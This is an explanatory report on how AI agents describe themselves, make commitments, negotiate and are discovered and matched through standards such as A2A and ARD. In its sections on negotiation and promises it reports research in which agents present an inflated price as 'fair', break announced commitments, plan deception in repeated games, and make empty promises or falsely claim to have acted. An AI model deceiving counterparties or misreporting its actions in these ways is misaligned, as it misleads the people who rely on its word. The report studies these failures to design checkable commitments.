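Suppose the company would pay up to €40 for the extraction and the provider would accept €25. Any price in between benefits both. If neither discloses its limit, each may hold out for too much and lose the deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) cites the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when both sides have private values, no trading rule can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade while keeping participation voluntary and honesty in each side's interest.

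Secrecy also makes deception possible. In an example from the same paper, a seller's agent whose lowest acceptable price is $1.29 offers the goods at $1.95 and calls this a "fair price", a claim the buyer cannot check.

The argument against disclosing a limit is that the other side can use it against the owner. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent sells a used car for $15,000 and is told to hide that the owner would accept $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. If the agent's description included the owner's limit, the buyer would already know it, and the owner could lose $3,000.

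Erdogan and colleagues measured both effects. They compared full disclosure, in which agents see each other's exact values, with coarse disclosure. In trades of several goods, coarse disclosure meant that each agent saw how the other ranked the goods. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, it meant that agents saw the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. These are some of their results, as shares of the maximum possible joint gain:

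| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trading ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With ten goods, full disclosure raised the joint gain for nine of the ten models, because exact values help agents find good exchanges among the many possible ones. In the auctions, finding a partner was easy, but agents lost deals by holding out for better prices. Sellers on every model asked for more above their costs once they saw the buyers' values, and buyers on nearly every model bid further below their own values. If the provider asks €38 because it knows the company can pay €40, and the company bids €27 because it knows the provider would accept €25, they make no deal and lose a joint gain of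 €15.

Disclosure also changed how the gain was split. When a seller running on GPT-5.1 made a single offer that the buyer could only accept or reject, full disclosure raised the seller's average share from 68.8% to 97.3%.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that an agent's offers, concessions and response times can reveal its owner's budget, even if the budget is left off the agent's card and the agent never mentions it. The paper proposes randomising the agent's behaviour, which cut the accuracy of such inferences by 43–50% while 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark for privacy in negotiations among agents, counts hints as partial leaks that can do as much harm as full ones.

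Partial disclosure seems the best compromise for a published description. The provider can publish its hard constraints, its list price and the order of its priorities, and keep its lowest price private. If exact values are needed, both sides can send them to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that proposed the trades with the highest joint gain and let either agent refuse. With full information it came close to the maximum, although agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information. Both sides must be able to trust the mediator, since it holds both their limits.

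These were small games with known payoffs, and the right level of disclosure depended on the model. A provider does not know which planners will read its card, so it cannot tune the card to their models. The case for disclosing less is clearest in auctions, because coarse information also gave better results there in all six pairings of different models tested.

### A promise as a commitment between two parties

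Researchers on multi-agent systems write a promise as a commitment

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

in which the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. Contract Checker's promise would have its provider as debtor, the company as creditor, "the company sends an English supply contract of up to 60 pages" as condition and "the provider returns the list of obligations within ten minutes" as result.

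*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) gives rules for what can happen after an agent makes a commitment. Suppose the provider makes the promise at nine in the morning. The commitment is active but conditional, so the provider owes nothing yet. At two o'clock the planner sends a 40-page contract, which makes the condition true and the commitment "detached". The list arrives at 2:07 and satisfies the commitment. If the planner had sent nothing before the offer ran out, the commitment would have expired. If the provider had withdrawn at noon, the commitment would have ended without a breach, but a withdrawal at 2:03 would have violated it.

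The rules record a violation only when the debtor cancels a detached commitment, so if a provider never answers, its commitment would stay detached indefinitely. A usable format has to record a missed deadline as a violation automatically.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, adds a third party to the formula, the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. For the contract review this could be a marketplace that both firms have joined. He also sets out who may change a commitment:

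| Operation | Who may perform it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment comes into force |
| Discharge | Debtor, by achieving the result | The debtor has kept the promise |
| Cancel | Debtor, within the group's rules | The debtor withdraws |
| Release | Creditor or group | The debtor owes nothing more |
| Delegate | New debtor or group | Another agent takes over the debt |
| Assign | Creditor, if authorised, or group | Another agent is owed the result |

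Singh considers the terms for revoking a commitment as important as the terms for satisfying it, because agents need some flexibility but others can't rely on a promise that the debtor can drop at will. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, keeps the original debtor ultimately responsible when it delegates a commitment. If Contract Checker passes the job to a subcontractor that fails, the company can still hold Contract Checker responsible.

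Language models are bad at tracking which promises still stand. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents in a simulated workplace chat make a promise to one person, then had that person or someone else cancel it. Without a written policy, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69% of runs after the person it had promised cancelled directly. The larger Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite mistake, dropping the promise in 89% of runs when a different colleague directly told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. With a written policy on who may cancel, GPT-6 Luna reached 49% accuracy, and adding a ledger in which the agent recorded its commitments raised that to 83%. A planner would therefore do better to keep the state of each promise in a record than to rely on the model's memory of the conversation.

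### Promises that an outsider can check

KQML and FIPA's message language defined messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents that exchanged them. Under FIPA's definition, an agent may inform another only of what it believes. Singh objected in the 1990s that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an agent has followed the standard, or which side is at fault when an exchange goes wrong. Even access to the code might not settle the matter, since two programs that store the same "beliefs" can act on them differently. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) restates the objection and calls definitions based on beliefs and intentions unsuited to independently built agents.

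Singh's alternative was to define a message by what it changes between the parties. The *Toolsuite* paper gives the example of a football referee, who changes the state of the game by calling a foul, while a fan who shouts "foul" does not. Similarly, "I will return the list within ten minutes" creates a commitment whatever the sender intends, and two timestamps show whether the sender kept it.

Recent experiments strengthen this argument. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public announcements to nine models in six economic games, then let each model act in private. The models departed from the announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and in most of those cases their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had agents write a private plan and then make their own announcements in repeated games. Agents that broke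 an announcement had usually planned to do so, in over 90% of cases in the conditions with the most deception. A definition based on intentions would have to treat these two kinds of failure differently, but a planner cannot see the private plans it would need to tell them apart. Under the commitment definition, it only has to compare the announcement with the action. The 56.6% figure is not a forecast for paid work, because the researchers chose the announcements and the models faced no penalty for breaking them.

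The social definition leaves out whether the debtor is likely to keep its word. To judge that, a planner needs evidence about the debtor's past behaviour or set-up.

In promise theory, which Mark Burgess developed in the 2000s for managing computer networks, an agent can promise only its own behaviour. The planner can promise to deliver a summary by three, but not that Contract Checker will finish by then. Before promising the summary, it should obtain promises from the agents it depends on. If four agents work one after another and each promises an answer within ten minutes, the planner has no basis for promising the manager a summary in half an hour, since they could take forty minutes. If each keeps its promise 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so only 81% of the time.

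In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to chatbots. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. For example, an agent might offer to email a summary when it has no email tool, to send a reminder tomorrow when it runs only in reply to messages, or to have a colleague call back when it cannot assign work to a colleague. They tested 293 requests that invite such promises. Without tools or any information about their set-up, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses.

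A description could help catch these promises before anyone relies on them. It would need to state whether the agent can act after its turn ends, schedule work, remember earlier sessions and bind third parties. Giving the small models these facts nearly halved their failures when no tool could do the job. The facts made no difference when a scheduler was available, because the models kept promising reminders without calling it.

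### Service-level agreements

Businesses already write promises in a form that programs can monitor, the service-level agreement, which sets minimum standards for a service. Web services had several languages for this, including WSLA and WS-Agreement. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *AgentSLA*, found no such language for AI agents and proposed one in JSON, so that it could travel over protocols such as A2A. An agreement consists of guarantee terms. Each term names an agent, any qualifying conditions and one or more objectives. With the definitions of its measures left out, Contract Checker's promise could look like this:

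```json
{
  "GuaranteeTerm": [{
    "Scope": [{"name": "Extraction", "Agent": "Contract Checker"}],
    "QualifyingCondition": [{
      "BoolExpression": {
        "type": "Comparison",
        "QoSMetric": "Contract length in pages",
        "operator": "LESS",
        "value": 61
      }
    }],
    "SLO": [{
      "name": "Answer within ten minutes",
      "BoolExpression": {
        "type": "Comparison",
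        "QoSMetric": "Response time in seconds",
        "operator": "LESS",
        "value": 600
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

This is close to a commitment whose condition is the qualifying condition and whose result is the objective (`SLO`). But Jouneaux and Cabot list no element for a refund or other penalty, so there is nowhere to write "or charges nothing".

The language can also set an objective for an average over a time window or a number of messages, and for the change from one window to the next, which would show whether an agent is getting slower or less accurate. An agent can meet an average target even when one request takes far longer than the rest. If it returns nine results in two minutes each and the tenth in an hour, its average is 7.8 minutes, which meets a target of ten minutes. For a single urgent contract, the planner therefore needs an objective that applies to every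 request.

### Conditional promises between programs

Some promises are useful only if the other side makes one too. Suppose the translation agent and Contract Checker could each share notes on the contract. Sharing costs an agent 1 and is worth 2 to the other, and each has 1 to begin with. They decide at the same moment, and only once:

| | Checker shares | Checker does not share |
|---|---|---|
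| Translator shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Translator does not share | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The translator's payoff comes first.) Each agent gains 1 by not sharing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and ordinary conditional commitments do not solve it. When each agent promises to share if the other shares, both can do nothing without breaking their promises, because neither condition is true at the start.

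Agents can avoid this problem by making the condition about the other agent's program. In the version that Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. Suppose both submit "if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise do not". Both then share and get 2. A player that switches to a different program faces an opponent that does not share, and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces this approach to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

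Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an extra comment in one program is enough to end it. If the two programs simulate each other instead, the simulations nest without end. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses proofs instead. Its agents cooperate without needing the same code, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

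The simplest such program, FairBot, shares if it can prove that the other program will share with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots share with each other instead of waiting forever. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot shares when it meets FairBot. FairBot's rule ensures that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true, and the proof system can verify this from the code. Löb's theorem states that a system able to prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" can also prove *P*. Both programs therefore find a proof of *P* and share.

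Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that two programs that never share are also in equilibrium.

An agent's description would have to contain its decision rule, in a language that another program can analyse, and evidence that the agent actually runs that rule. These requirements are hard to meet because a language model's decisions depend on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to analyse in this way, and A2A deliberately lets agents keep their workings private. A more realistic design might put a small, readable program in control of the one action that matters, in this case releasing the notes, and publish only that program. Its condition for releasing them could be that the other agent has published a matching commitment, which both agents can check before either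 acts.

### What current standards carry

The only explicit preference in an A2A 1.0 card is the order in which it lists the agent's interfaces. The accepted media types and login requirements work as hard constraints. Neither the card nor an MCP tool listing has fields for utilities, conditional preferences, bundle prices or commitments.

The messages agents exchange are no more precise. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of agent protocols, finds that many current protocols omit or simplify the layer that used to distinguish a request from a rejection, leaving each agent to infer what the other means. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol, which the standards body Ecma International published in December 2025, goes further by having models translate ordinary language into each agent's own vocabulary. This translation makes it easier to mistake a statement of an agent's usual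 speed for a promise.

A2A's extension list could carry an AgentSLA agreement, or a short list of constraints and priorities, without any change to the protocol. Providers and planners would first have to agree on an extension, and on who is bound by the agent's promises when the agent card's optional `provider` field is empty.

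## Publishing descriptions and finding an agent that fits a task

The company's planner can consider Contract Checker only if it receives the agent's card. The planner can fetch the card from the provider's domain, search a registry, leave the choice to a broker, or broadcast a request and wait for bids.

### Four routes to a planner

A2A agents publish their cards at a fixed path on their own domains, so any program that knows the domain can read the card. This suits a company that already deals with the provider, but a planner that doesn't know an agent's address can't find out what the agent offers. A draft directory protocol at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a directory that collects the cards and answers queries about them.

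Such a directory is called a registry, and its operator decides what to include. According to Microsoft, GitHub's agent finder lets the coding assistant Copilot search either GitHub's curated catalogue of public resources or a company's private registry.

A broker goes further by picking an agent, passing on the text and returning the result, much as KQML's facilitator forwarded agent B's reply to agent A. The customer and the provider need not learn each other's identity. This is a drawback for the contract review, because the company cannot record how well a particular agent performs without knowing which agent it used.

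In a broadcast system such as Smith's Contract Net, agents do not have to publish anything beforehand. They describe themselves in their bids, which can be specific to the job, such as a price for a particular 40-page contract. But every listener learns about the job, and asking 10,000 agents takes 10,000 messages per task.

| Route | Openness | Privacy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on the provider's domain | Anyone with a domain can publish | Anyone can read the card, but no third party sees the search | The provider writes the text and nobody filters it |
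| Registry | Depends on the operator's rules | The operator sees what planners search for | The operator decides what to list and how to rank it |
| Broker | Limited to agents the broker uses | Customer and provider can stay unknown to each other, but the broker sees the contract | The broker chooses the agent |
| Broadcast | Any agent on the channel can bid | Every listener sees the request | The planner chooses among the bids |

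Engineers disagree about how widely agent discovery can work. In IETF notes from a meeting in Vienna about forming a working group on the subject, Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole Internet unsolvable. He wanted to limit the work to single organisations, which could adapt the directory standards they already have for their staff. The group now exists, and the charter in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) covers how a program can find out the public properties of an AI resource before selecting or calling it. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found overlaps and conflicts among the many proposals already under development at several standards bodies and open-source projects.

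### One search under Agentic Resource Discovery

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft specification, combines the first two routes. Providers publish catalogues on their own domains, and registries collect these catalogues and answer searches. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face and Nvidia, released the draft on 17 June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*.

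The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) is currently at version 0.91, dated 26 August and still marked as a proposal. Bu, Guha and Smith object to how most language models now choose tools, which is by reading every available description at once. This fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in, and cannot work with thousands of agents. ARD moves the choice to a separate search service, so the model reads only the few descriptions the service returns.

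To take part, Contract Checker's provider first writes a catalogue, a JSON file at a fixed path on its domain. Lasn, in *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider so agents...*, which describes adding a catalogue to a website of prediction-market data, lists what version 0.91 requires of each entry: an identifier, a display name, a type, and either the address of the full description or the description itself. With a placeholder for the address, the provider's entry might be:

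```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:legal.example:contracts:checker",
  "displayName": "Contract Checker",
  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "(the address of the agent card)",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "list what each party must do under this supply contract",
    "find the delivery deadlines in a supply agreement"
  ]
}
```

The entry points to the A2A card instead of replacing it. The same wrapper can hold an MCP server or any other resource, since a planner can read the kind of resource from the `type` field. The identifier contains the provider's domain, here `legal.example`.

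The optional `representativeQueries` field holds two to five requests that a customer might make, which registries use to build their search index. According to the PyPI page for *ard-publish*, a tool for writing these catalogues, an entry without them is valid but no search will return it. That may not be true of every registry, but one that indexes only sample requests would have nothing to index for such an entry.

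Next, a registry fetches the catalogue and adds the entry to its index. When the company's planner needs an agent, it sends the registry a search in ordinary language:

```json
{
  "query": {"text": "extract each party's obligations from an English supply contract"},
  "pageSize": 3
}
```

The registry replies with up to three results in order. In a sample reply from AGNTCY (2026), each result has the entry's identifier, name, type, address, source registry and score. A travel agent that matches a request for a flight to Tokyo scores 95. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures only relevance. API Evangelist quotes the specification's rule that nobody may treat the score as a rating of safety or compliance. ARD does not prescribe how registries compute it, so scores from different registries are not comparable.

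The reply can also contain referrals, the addresses of other registries worth querying. Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, told InfoQ (2026) that the aim is to have many search services that differ in what they index, whom they serve and how they rank results, rather than one global catalogue. Registries have to support search, but Bu and colleagues make listing everything they hold optional, so a planner may be unable to find out which agents a registry left out.

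ARD is not involved after the planner chooses Contract Checker. The planner fetches the agent card, connects to the agent directly over A2A and sends the contract. Unlike a broker, the registry never receives the contract. It does receive the search query, so the planner should describe the task without naming the other party.

Version 0.91 based the description format on JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which a file can state which published vocabularies its terms come from. This revives part of the Semantic Web approach behind OWL-S, but makes it optional, and existing catalogues remain valid. A provider could use an additional vocabulary to add Mittal's reliability figures to an entry without waiting for a new version of ARD. A registry that didn't recognise the terms would keep them but not search by them. Bu and colleagues don't specify which vocabularies registries should recognise.

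### How few catalogues there are

In July 2026, API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) requested a catalogue from 37,751 reachable domains and found nine publishers (0.02%), including Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. By comparison, 0.3% of hosts returned an agent card in APIs.io's July count. Four of the nine catalogues passed ARD's own test, but none conformed fully to both ARD and the data model it builds on. Of the eleven companies behind ARD, only Hugging Face and Cisco had published a catalogue on any of the 127 domains checked, and Cisco's failed the test.

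Some failures came from changes to the specification. Two providers still used identifiers beginning with `urn:ai:`, the official form until the project changed it to `urn:air:`. The file has also moved from `ai-catalog.json` to `ard.json`, so the July count, which used the old address, is already out of date. More changes are likely because, according to PyPI, ARD has also been before the IETF since 30 October 2026 as three drafts, which contain new requirements for how a server should deliver the file.

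Publishing a catalogue does not ensure that a registry will include it. Lasn published nine entries for a site, but found that the site's firewall was blocking registries as suspected bots. After fixing this, Lasn searched for the site on a public registry on 23 September. A search for a trading question the site could answer did not return it. A search for the site's name returned entries, but the registry had written them itself and had not read any of Lasn's nine.

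The links between registries barely exist either. API Evangelist queried all four reference registries and found that every referral led to another index run by the same operator. The ARD part of the contract example is therefore still mostly a design. For now, a company would probably do better with a private registry of a few dozen agents chosen by its staff.

### What a domain name and a signature prove

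The domain in an ARD identifier has to match the identity the publisher declares for its catalogue. If a registry fetches Contract Checker's entry from `legal.example`, a planner has good evidence that whoever controls `legal.example` published it. Among the entries Lasn found, the registry's own entries about the site carried the registry's domain, `ora.ai`, so a planner could tell that they did not come from the site.

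The evidence is weaker once a description has been copied by several parties. A registry could change "up to 60 pages" to "up to 600 pages", by mistake or to make its results look better. A digital signature lets the planner detect such changes. The provider computes the signature from the text and a private key that only the provider holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the signed content has changed.

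specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* gives the steps for a signed catalogue. The program fetches the public keys from the publisher's identity address, removes the signature from the trust manifest (the part of the catalogue that identifies the publisher), puts the rest into a standard form so that spacing and field order make no difference, and checks the signature with the key it names. The guide adds a harder question, which is whether someone able to alter the catalogue could also alter the keys. If both are on the same web server, an intruder can change the text, sign it with a new key and publish that key in place of the old one. The check would then succeed and prove nothing.

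If the keys are stored safely, a planner can check the signature on Contract Checker's card to confirm that the key holder signed exactly this text. The signature does not show that "600 pages", the success rate, the server location or any other statement on the card is true, because the provider can sign a false statement. The card may also be out of date, since last year's version still passes the check unless it includes an expiry date. Nor does the signature prove that the agent at the listed address still runs on the same model, or that `legal.example` belongs to the well-known firm with a similar name.

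Publishers can add evidence from others. API Evangelist rated Roboflow's catalogue the best of the nine partly because it included an attestation (a third party's signed statement) of a SOC 2 audit, which examines a company's controls, such as those on data security. It is safer to send a confidential contract to a provider with such an audit, but auditors do not test how often the provider's agent assigns an obligation to the wrong party.

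Google presents ARD as a way to find out where a capability is, which one to use, and whether it is safe to connect. Domains and signatures help in judging safety by showing who the other party is. Choosing which capability to use depends on matching capabilities to the task.

### Matching by logic

Paolucci and his co-authors, whose matching work used DAML-S, sorted matches into four degrees. They compared inputs and outputs separately, but the idea is easier to see with whole tasks. Suppose the planner requests an agent that extracts obligations from English supply contracts:

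| Degree | Described tasks, compared with the request | Example: extracts obligations from... |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same | English supply contracts |
| Plug-in | Broader | English commercial contracts |
| Subsumes | Narrower | English supply contracts of up to 60 pages |
| Fail | Neither broader nor narrower | English leases |

The program needs an ontology to work this out because it cannot tell from the words alone that a supply contract is a kind of commercial contract. Plug-in ranks above subsumes because an agent that can handle every commercial contract can handle a supply contract, while an agent with a narrower range may not be able to handle the contract at hand. Li and Horrocks later added a degree for descriptions that only partly overlap with the request.

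Contract Checker gets only the third degree of match here because it has a page limit and the request doesn't give the contract's length. If the planner adds that the contract is 40 pages long, the result improves to plug-in, because Contract Checker accepts contracts of up to 60 pages. If the contract is 70 pages long, the result is a fail. The planner should therefore state everything relevant it knows about the task.

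A plug-in match treats "commercial contracts" in a provider's description as covering every kind of commercial contract. This favours vague descriptions, because a provider that has tested its agent on two kinds will match more requests by writing "commercial contracts" than by listing those two.

The order also has to be reversed for properties. A capability's description has to cover the request, but a property's description has to fall within it. Suppose the company requires servers in the EU. An agent with servers in Frankfurt meets the request completely, because its description is narrower. An agent with servers "in Europe" has a broader description and might send the contract to London, which is outside the EU. A program that applied a single rule to the whole card would therefore misjudge either capabilities or properties.

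### Near matches

Few real offers will match exactly, and a bare "fail" gives the planner no useful information. The logical method of Di Noia and colleagues has two operations for finding what prevents a match. Let *D* be the request and *S* an agent's description, and let *S* ⊓ *H* mean that *S* and *H* both hold.

If an agent's description *S* is compatible with a request *D* but does not guarantee it, *concept abduction* searches for an addition *H* such that anything satisfying *S* ⊓ *H* also satisfies *D*. *H* is what the planner would have to assume about the agent. If *S* contradicts *D*, *concept contraction* first splits *D* into a part *G* to give up and a part *K* to keep, where *K* is compatible with *S*.

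Suppose the company wants an agent that extracts obligations, reads English, runs on servers in the EU, costs at most €40 per contract and deletes the text afterwards. Contract Checker's description meets the first three requirements and does not cover the other two. Nothing in it contradicts the request, so *H* is "costs at most €40 and deletes the text".

A rival agent also extracts obligations from English contracts. It costs €20 and its servers are in Virginia, but its description doesn't mention whether it deletes the text. The planner gives up the requirement for EU servers (*G*) and keeps the rest of the request (*K*). To match *K*, the planner has to assume only that the agent deletes the text.

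The planner can act on both results by asking Contract Checker's provider about price and deletion, and asking the company whether the server location is negotiable. This works because the logic treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false, which is sensible when agent cards leave out so much.

Ranking offers by the number of assumptions they need would give an unknown price the same weight as an unknown deletion policy, but the company's lawyers would not consider the two equally serious.

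The larger obstacle is again the lack of a shared vocabulary. If a language model translated the free text of A2A cards into formulas, the logic would not detect its mistakes. Other researchers combined logic with text similarity to make matching more tolerant. Di Noia and colleagues object that these hybrids can no longer be used to explain a result or work out how to revise a request.

### Matching by text

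Current registries mostly rely on text to match tasks with agents. The oldest method counts the words that a task and an agent's description share. BM25, a standard formula for this, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so "indemnification" counts for more than "contract". It reliably finds exact terms but misses synonyms.

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors **q** of the query and **d** of the description:

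cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The registry can compute the vectors of all its descriptions in advance. For each search, it then computes only the query's vector and makes many quick comparisons with the stored vectors. A search for "who must do what under this agreement" can find Contract Checker even if its card contains none of those words.

Encoding a description as a single vector loses detail. "Translates contracts from German into English" and "translates contracts from English into German" cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so their vectors will usually be close, and a planner that needs a German contract translated into English may get the wrong agent. "Up to 6 pages" and "up to 60 pages" have the same problem. A filter on a separate field handles limits like these better, if the provider has supplied that field.

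Many systems therefore add a second stage, reranking. A larger model reads the query together with each of the top candidates, perhaps twenty, and reorders them. It can account for details such as the direction of a translation or a page limit. It is too slow to run on thousands of descriptions, so it cannot recover an agent that the first stage missed. It also relies on the provider's own description of what the agent can do, which the provider can word to rank higher.

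### Whether search finds agents that succeed

Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentSearchBench* how well text matching finds agents that can do a given task. They collected 9,759 agents from OpenAI's GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the Agent.ai platform, and were able to run 7,867 of them.

They used the agents' documentation to generate 2,952 executable queries, which are specific enough to give directly to an agent. Of these, 500 combined several subtasks. They also wrote 259 general task descriptions and linked each to about ten queries that are concrete cases of it. For example, "Help me manage our supplier contracts" would be a general description, and "list the supplier's obligations in this contract" would be an executable query.

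For each query, the researchers chose twenty promising agents and ran them, for a total of 66,740 runs. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 5, and an agent counted as suitable if it scored at least 4. For a general task description, an agent's result depended on how many of the linked queries it completed. Suitability therefore depended on performance rather than on the agent's description, except that in the reference rankings an agent that completed a task its documentation did not cover could get half credit. This slightly favours methods that rely on the documentation.

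The main measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when a search places suitable agents nearer the top. A suitable agent in place *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) to the total, so first place adds 1, second place 0.63 and fifth place 0.39. NDCG@5 is the total for the first five places divided by the highest possible total. If at least five suitable agents exist but the search places only two of them in the top five, in second and fourth place, the total is 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06 out of a possible 2.95. This gives a score of 0.36, or 36 on a scale of 0 to 100. With the same two agents in first and second place, the score would be 55.

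Wu and colleagues report a best NDCG@5 of 37.5 on the executable queries, by ToolRet, a model trained to find tools. The best on the general descriptions is 23.1, by the embedding model BGE. These columns are probably mislabelled and score only the first agent in each list. For all thirteen search methods, the NDCG@5 equals the precision@5 (the share of the first five agents that are suitable) to two decimal places. The two measures are always equal for a list of one, but it is very unlikely that they would match this closely for every method with lists of five. ToolRet's recall, the share of all suitable agents that it found, is also only 2.85% in the matching column. With a list of five, that would mean about 66 suitable agents per query, although the researchers ran only twenty on each, while a list of one would mean about 13.

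So 37.5 is probably the percentage of queries for which the first agent in ToolRet's list was suitable. The scores for five places are then most likely in the next column, 31.7 for queries and 20.1 for general descriptions. On either reading, a planner that took the top result would choose an unsuitable agent more than half the time, and would do worse with a vague request.

The comparison between methods is less certain. The researchers chose the twenty agents to run by combining the scores of BM25, BGE and ToolRet, then evaluated those same three methods. An agent they did not run could not count as suitable, which put methods that favoured other agents at a disadvantage. The three methods took three of the top four places on the executable queries. BM25 scored 32.4, compared with 25.3 for an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, but it probably also benefited from queries that a model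 had written from the documentation. The methods ranked in roughly the same order on more realistic queries from other benchmarks but scored lower, partly because some of those queries had no suitable agent in the collection.

Finding agents for every part of a job was harder still. The completeness score, which reflects how often the agents found could satisfy the whole request, reached 57.5% on executable queries with twenty places in the results, but never exceeded 3.4% on general descriptions. The company's planner avoids some of this difficulty by splitting the review into four specific tasks before it searches.

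### Reranking and brief trial runs

For the reranking test, Wu and colleagues gave each method the twenty agents that had performed best on a task, in place of whatever a first-stage search would have found. All twenty were fairly good candidates, so even a random order scored about 50:

| Method | NDCG@5, executable queries | NDCG@5, general descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 51.0 | 48.3 |
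| BGE reranker | 59.8 | 60.6 |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 64.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen reranker 4B | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 |

Reading the descriptions closely thus adds about 14 to 16 points over chance. On specific queries, a specialised model with 4 billion parameters did as well as GPT-5.2, which matters for a registry that has to rerank every search. GPT-5.2 did better on the general task descriptions, especially in choosing the top-ranked agent, where it scored 66.0, compared with 53.0 for a random order and between 48 and 58 for the other rerankers. A planner that needed only one agent for a vaguely stated job would have gained almost nothing from most of the other rerankers. Newer models may do better, but they would still rely on the same descriptions, and agents with similar descriptions can perform very differently.

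The researchers therefore tried adding evidence of how the agents behave. In the simplest change, they indexed each agent's full documentation, including examples of its use, instead of only the short description, and most search methods improved. They also tested brief trial runs, in which a language model wrote a few sample queries for the task, the candidate agents answered them, and the reranker used the answers along with the descriptions. Unlike challenge tasks, these queries had no known answers, so the reranker had to judge which response was best.

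The trial runs changed ranking quality little. On 100 general descriptions, NDCG@5 rose from 57.9 to 58.2 for the BGE reranker, from 60.8 to 61.7 for Tool-Rank and from 61.0 to 61.9 for Qwen, but fell from 61.3 to 59.6 for GPT-5.2. When more of the ranking was scored, all four improved by less than 1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the statement in Wu and colleagues' abstract that such signals can "substantially improve ranking quality". With only 100 tasks, changes of about a point could also be due to chance.

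They did find that trials help more when the agents' answers differ widely. If all twenty agents list much the same obligations for a simple two-page contract, the planner gains little from running them all. A contract with a difficult indemnification clause would distinguish the agents better, provided the reranker can identify the correct reading of the clause.

The same doubt applies to the benchmark's labels, because a language model decided which runs had succeeded. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in AI checked 500 runs and agreed with the model in 96.7% of cases. That is reassuring for most everyday tasks, but an AI researcher may be no better than the model at noticing that a fluent summary has confused which party indemnifies the other. If both miss the mistake, they will agree that a failed run succeeded.

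## Choosing a team from the descriptions

Suppose the company's searches return five agents that can together do the contract review. Each charges a flat fee per contract, no matter how many tasks the planner assigns it.

| Agent | Tasks | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | Translate, extract obligations | $5 |
| B | Extract obligations, check against policy | $6 |
| C | Check against policy, summarise | $5 |
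| D | Translate | $2 |
| E | Summarise | $1 |

If the planner hired all five, the company would spend $19 and pay for every task twice.

### Covering every task at the lowest price

Let *T* be the set of required tasks, *S*ᵢ the tasks that agent *i* can do, and *c*ᵢ its price. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the planner hires agent *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The planner has to choose the *x*ᵢ that

minimise Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

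on the condition that, for every task in *T*, at least one hired agent can do it. This is known as the set cover problem. In the example, the cheapest solution is D, B and E at $9. The smallest is A and C at $10, since no other pair covers all four tasks.

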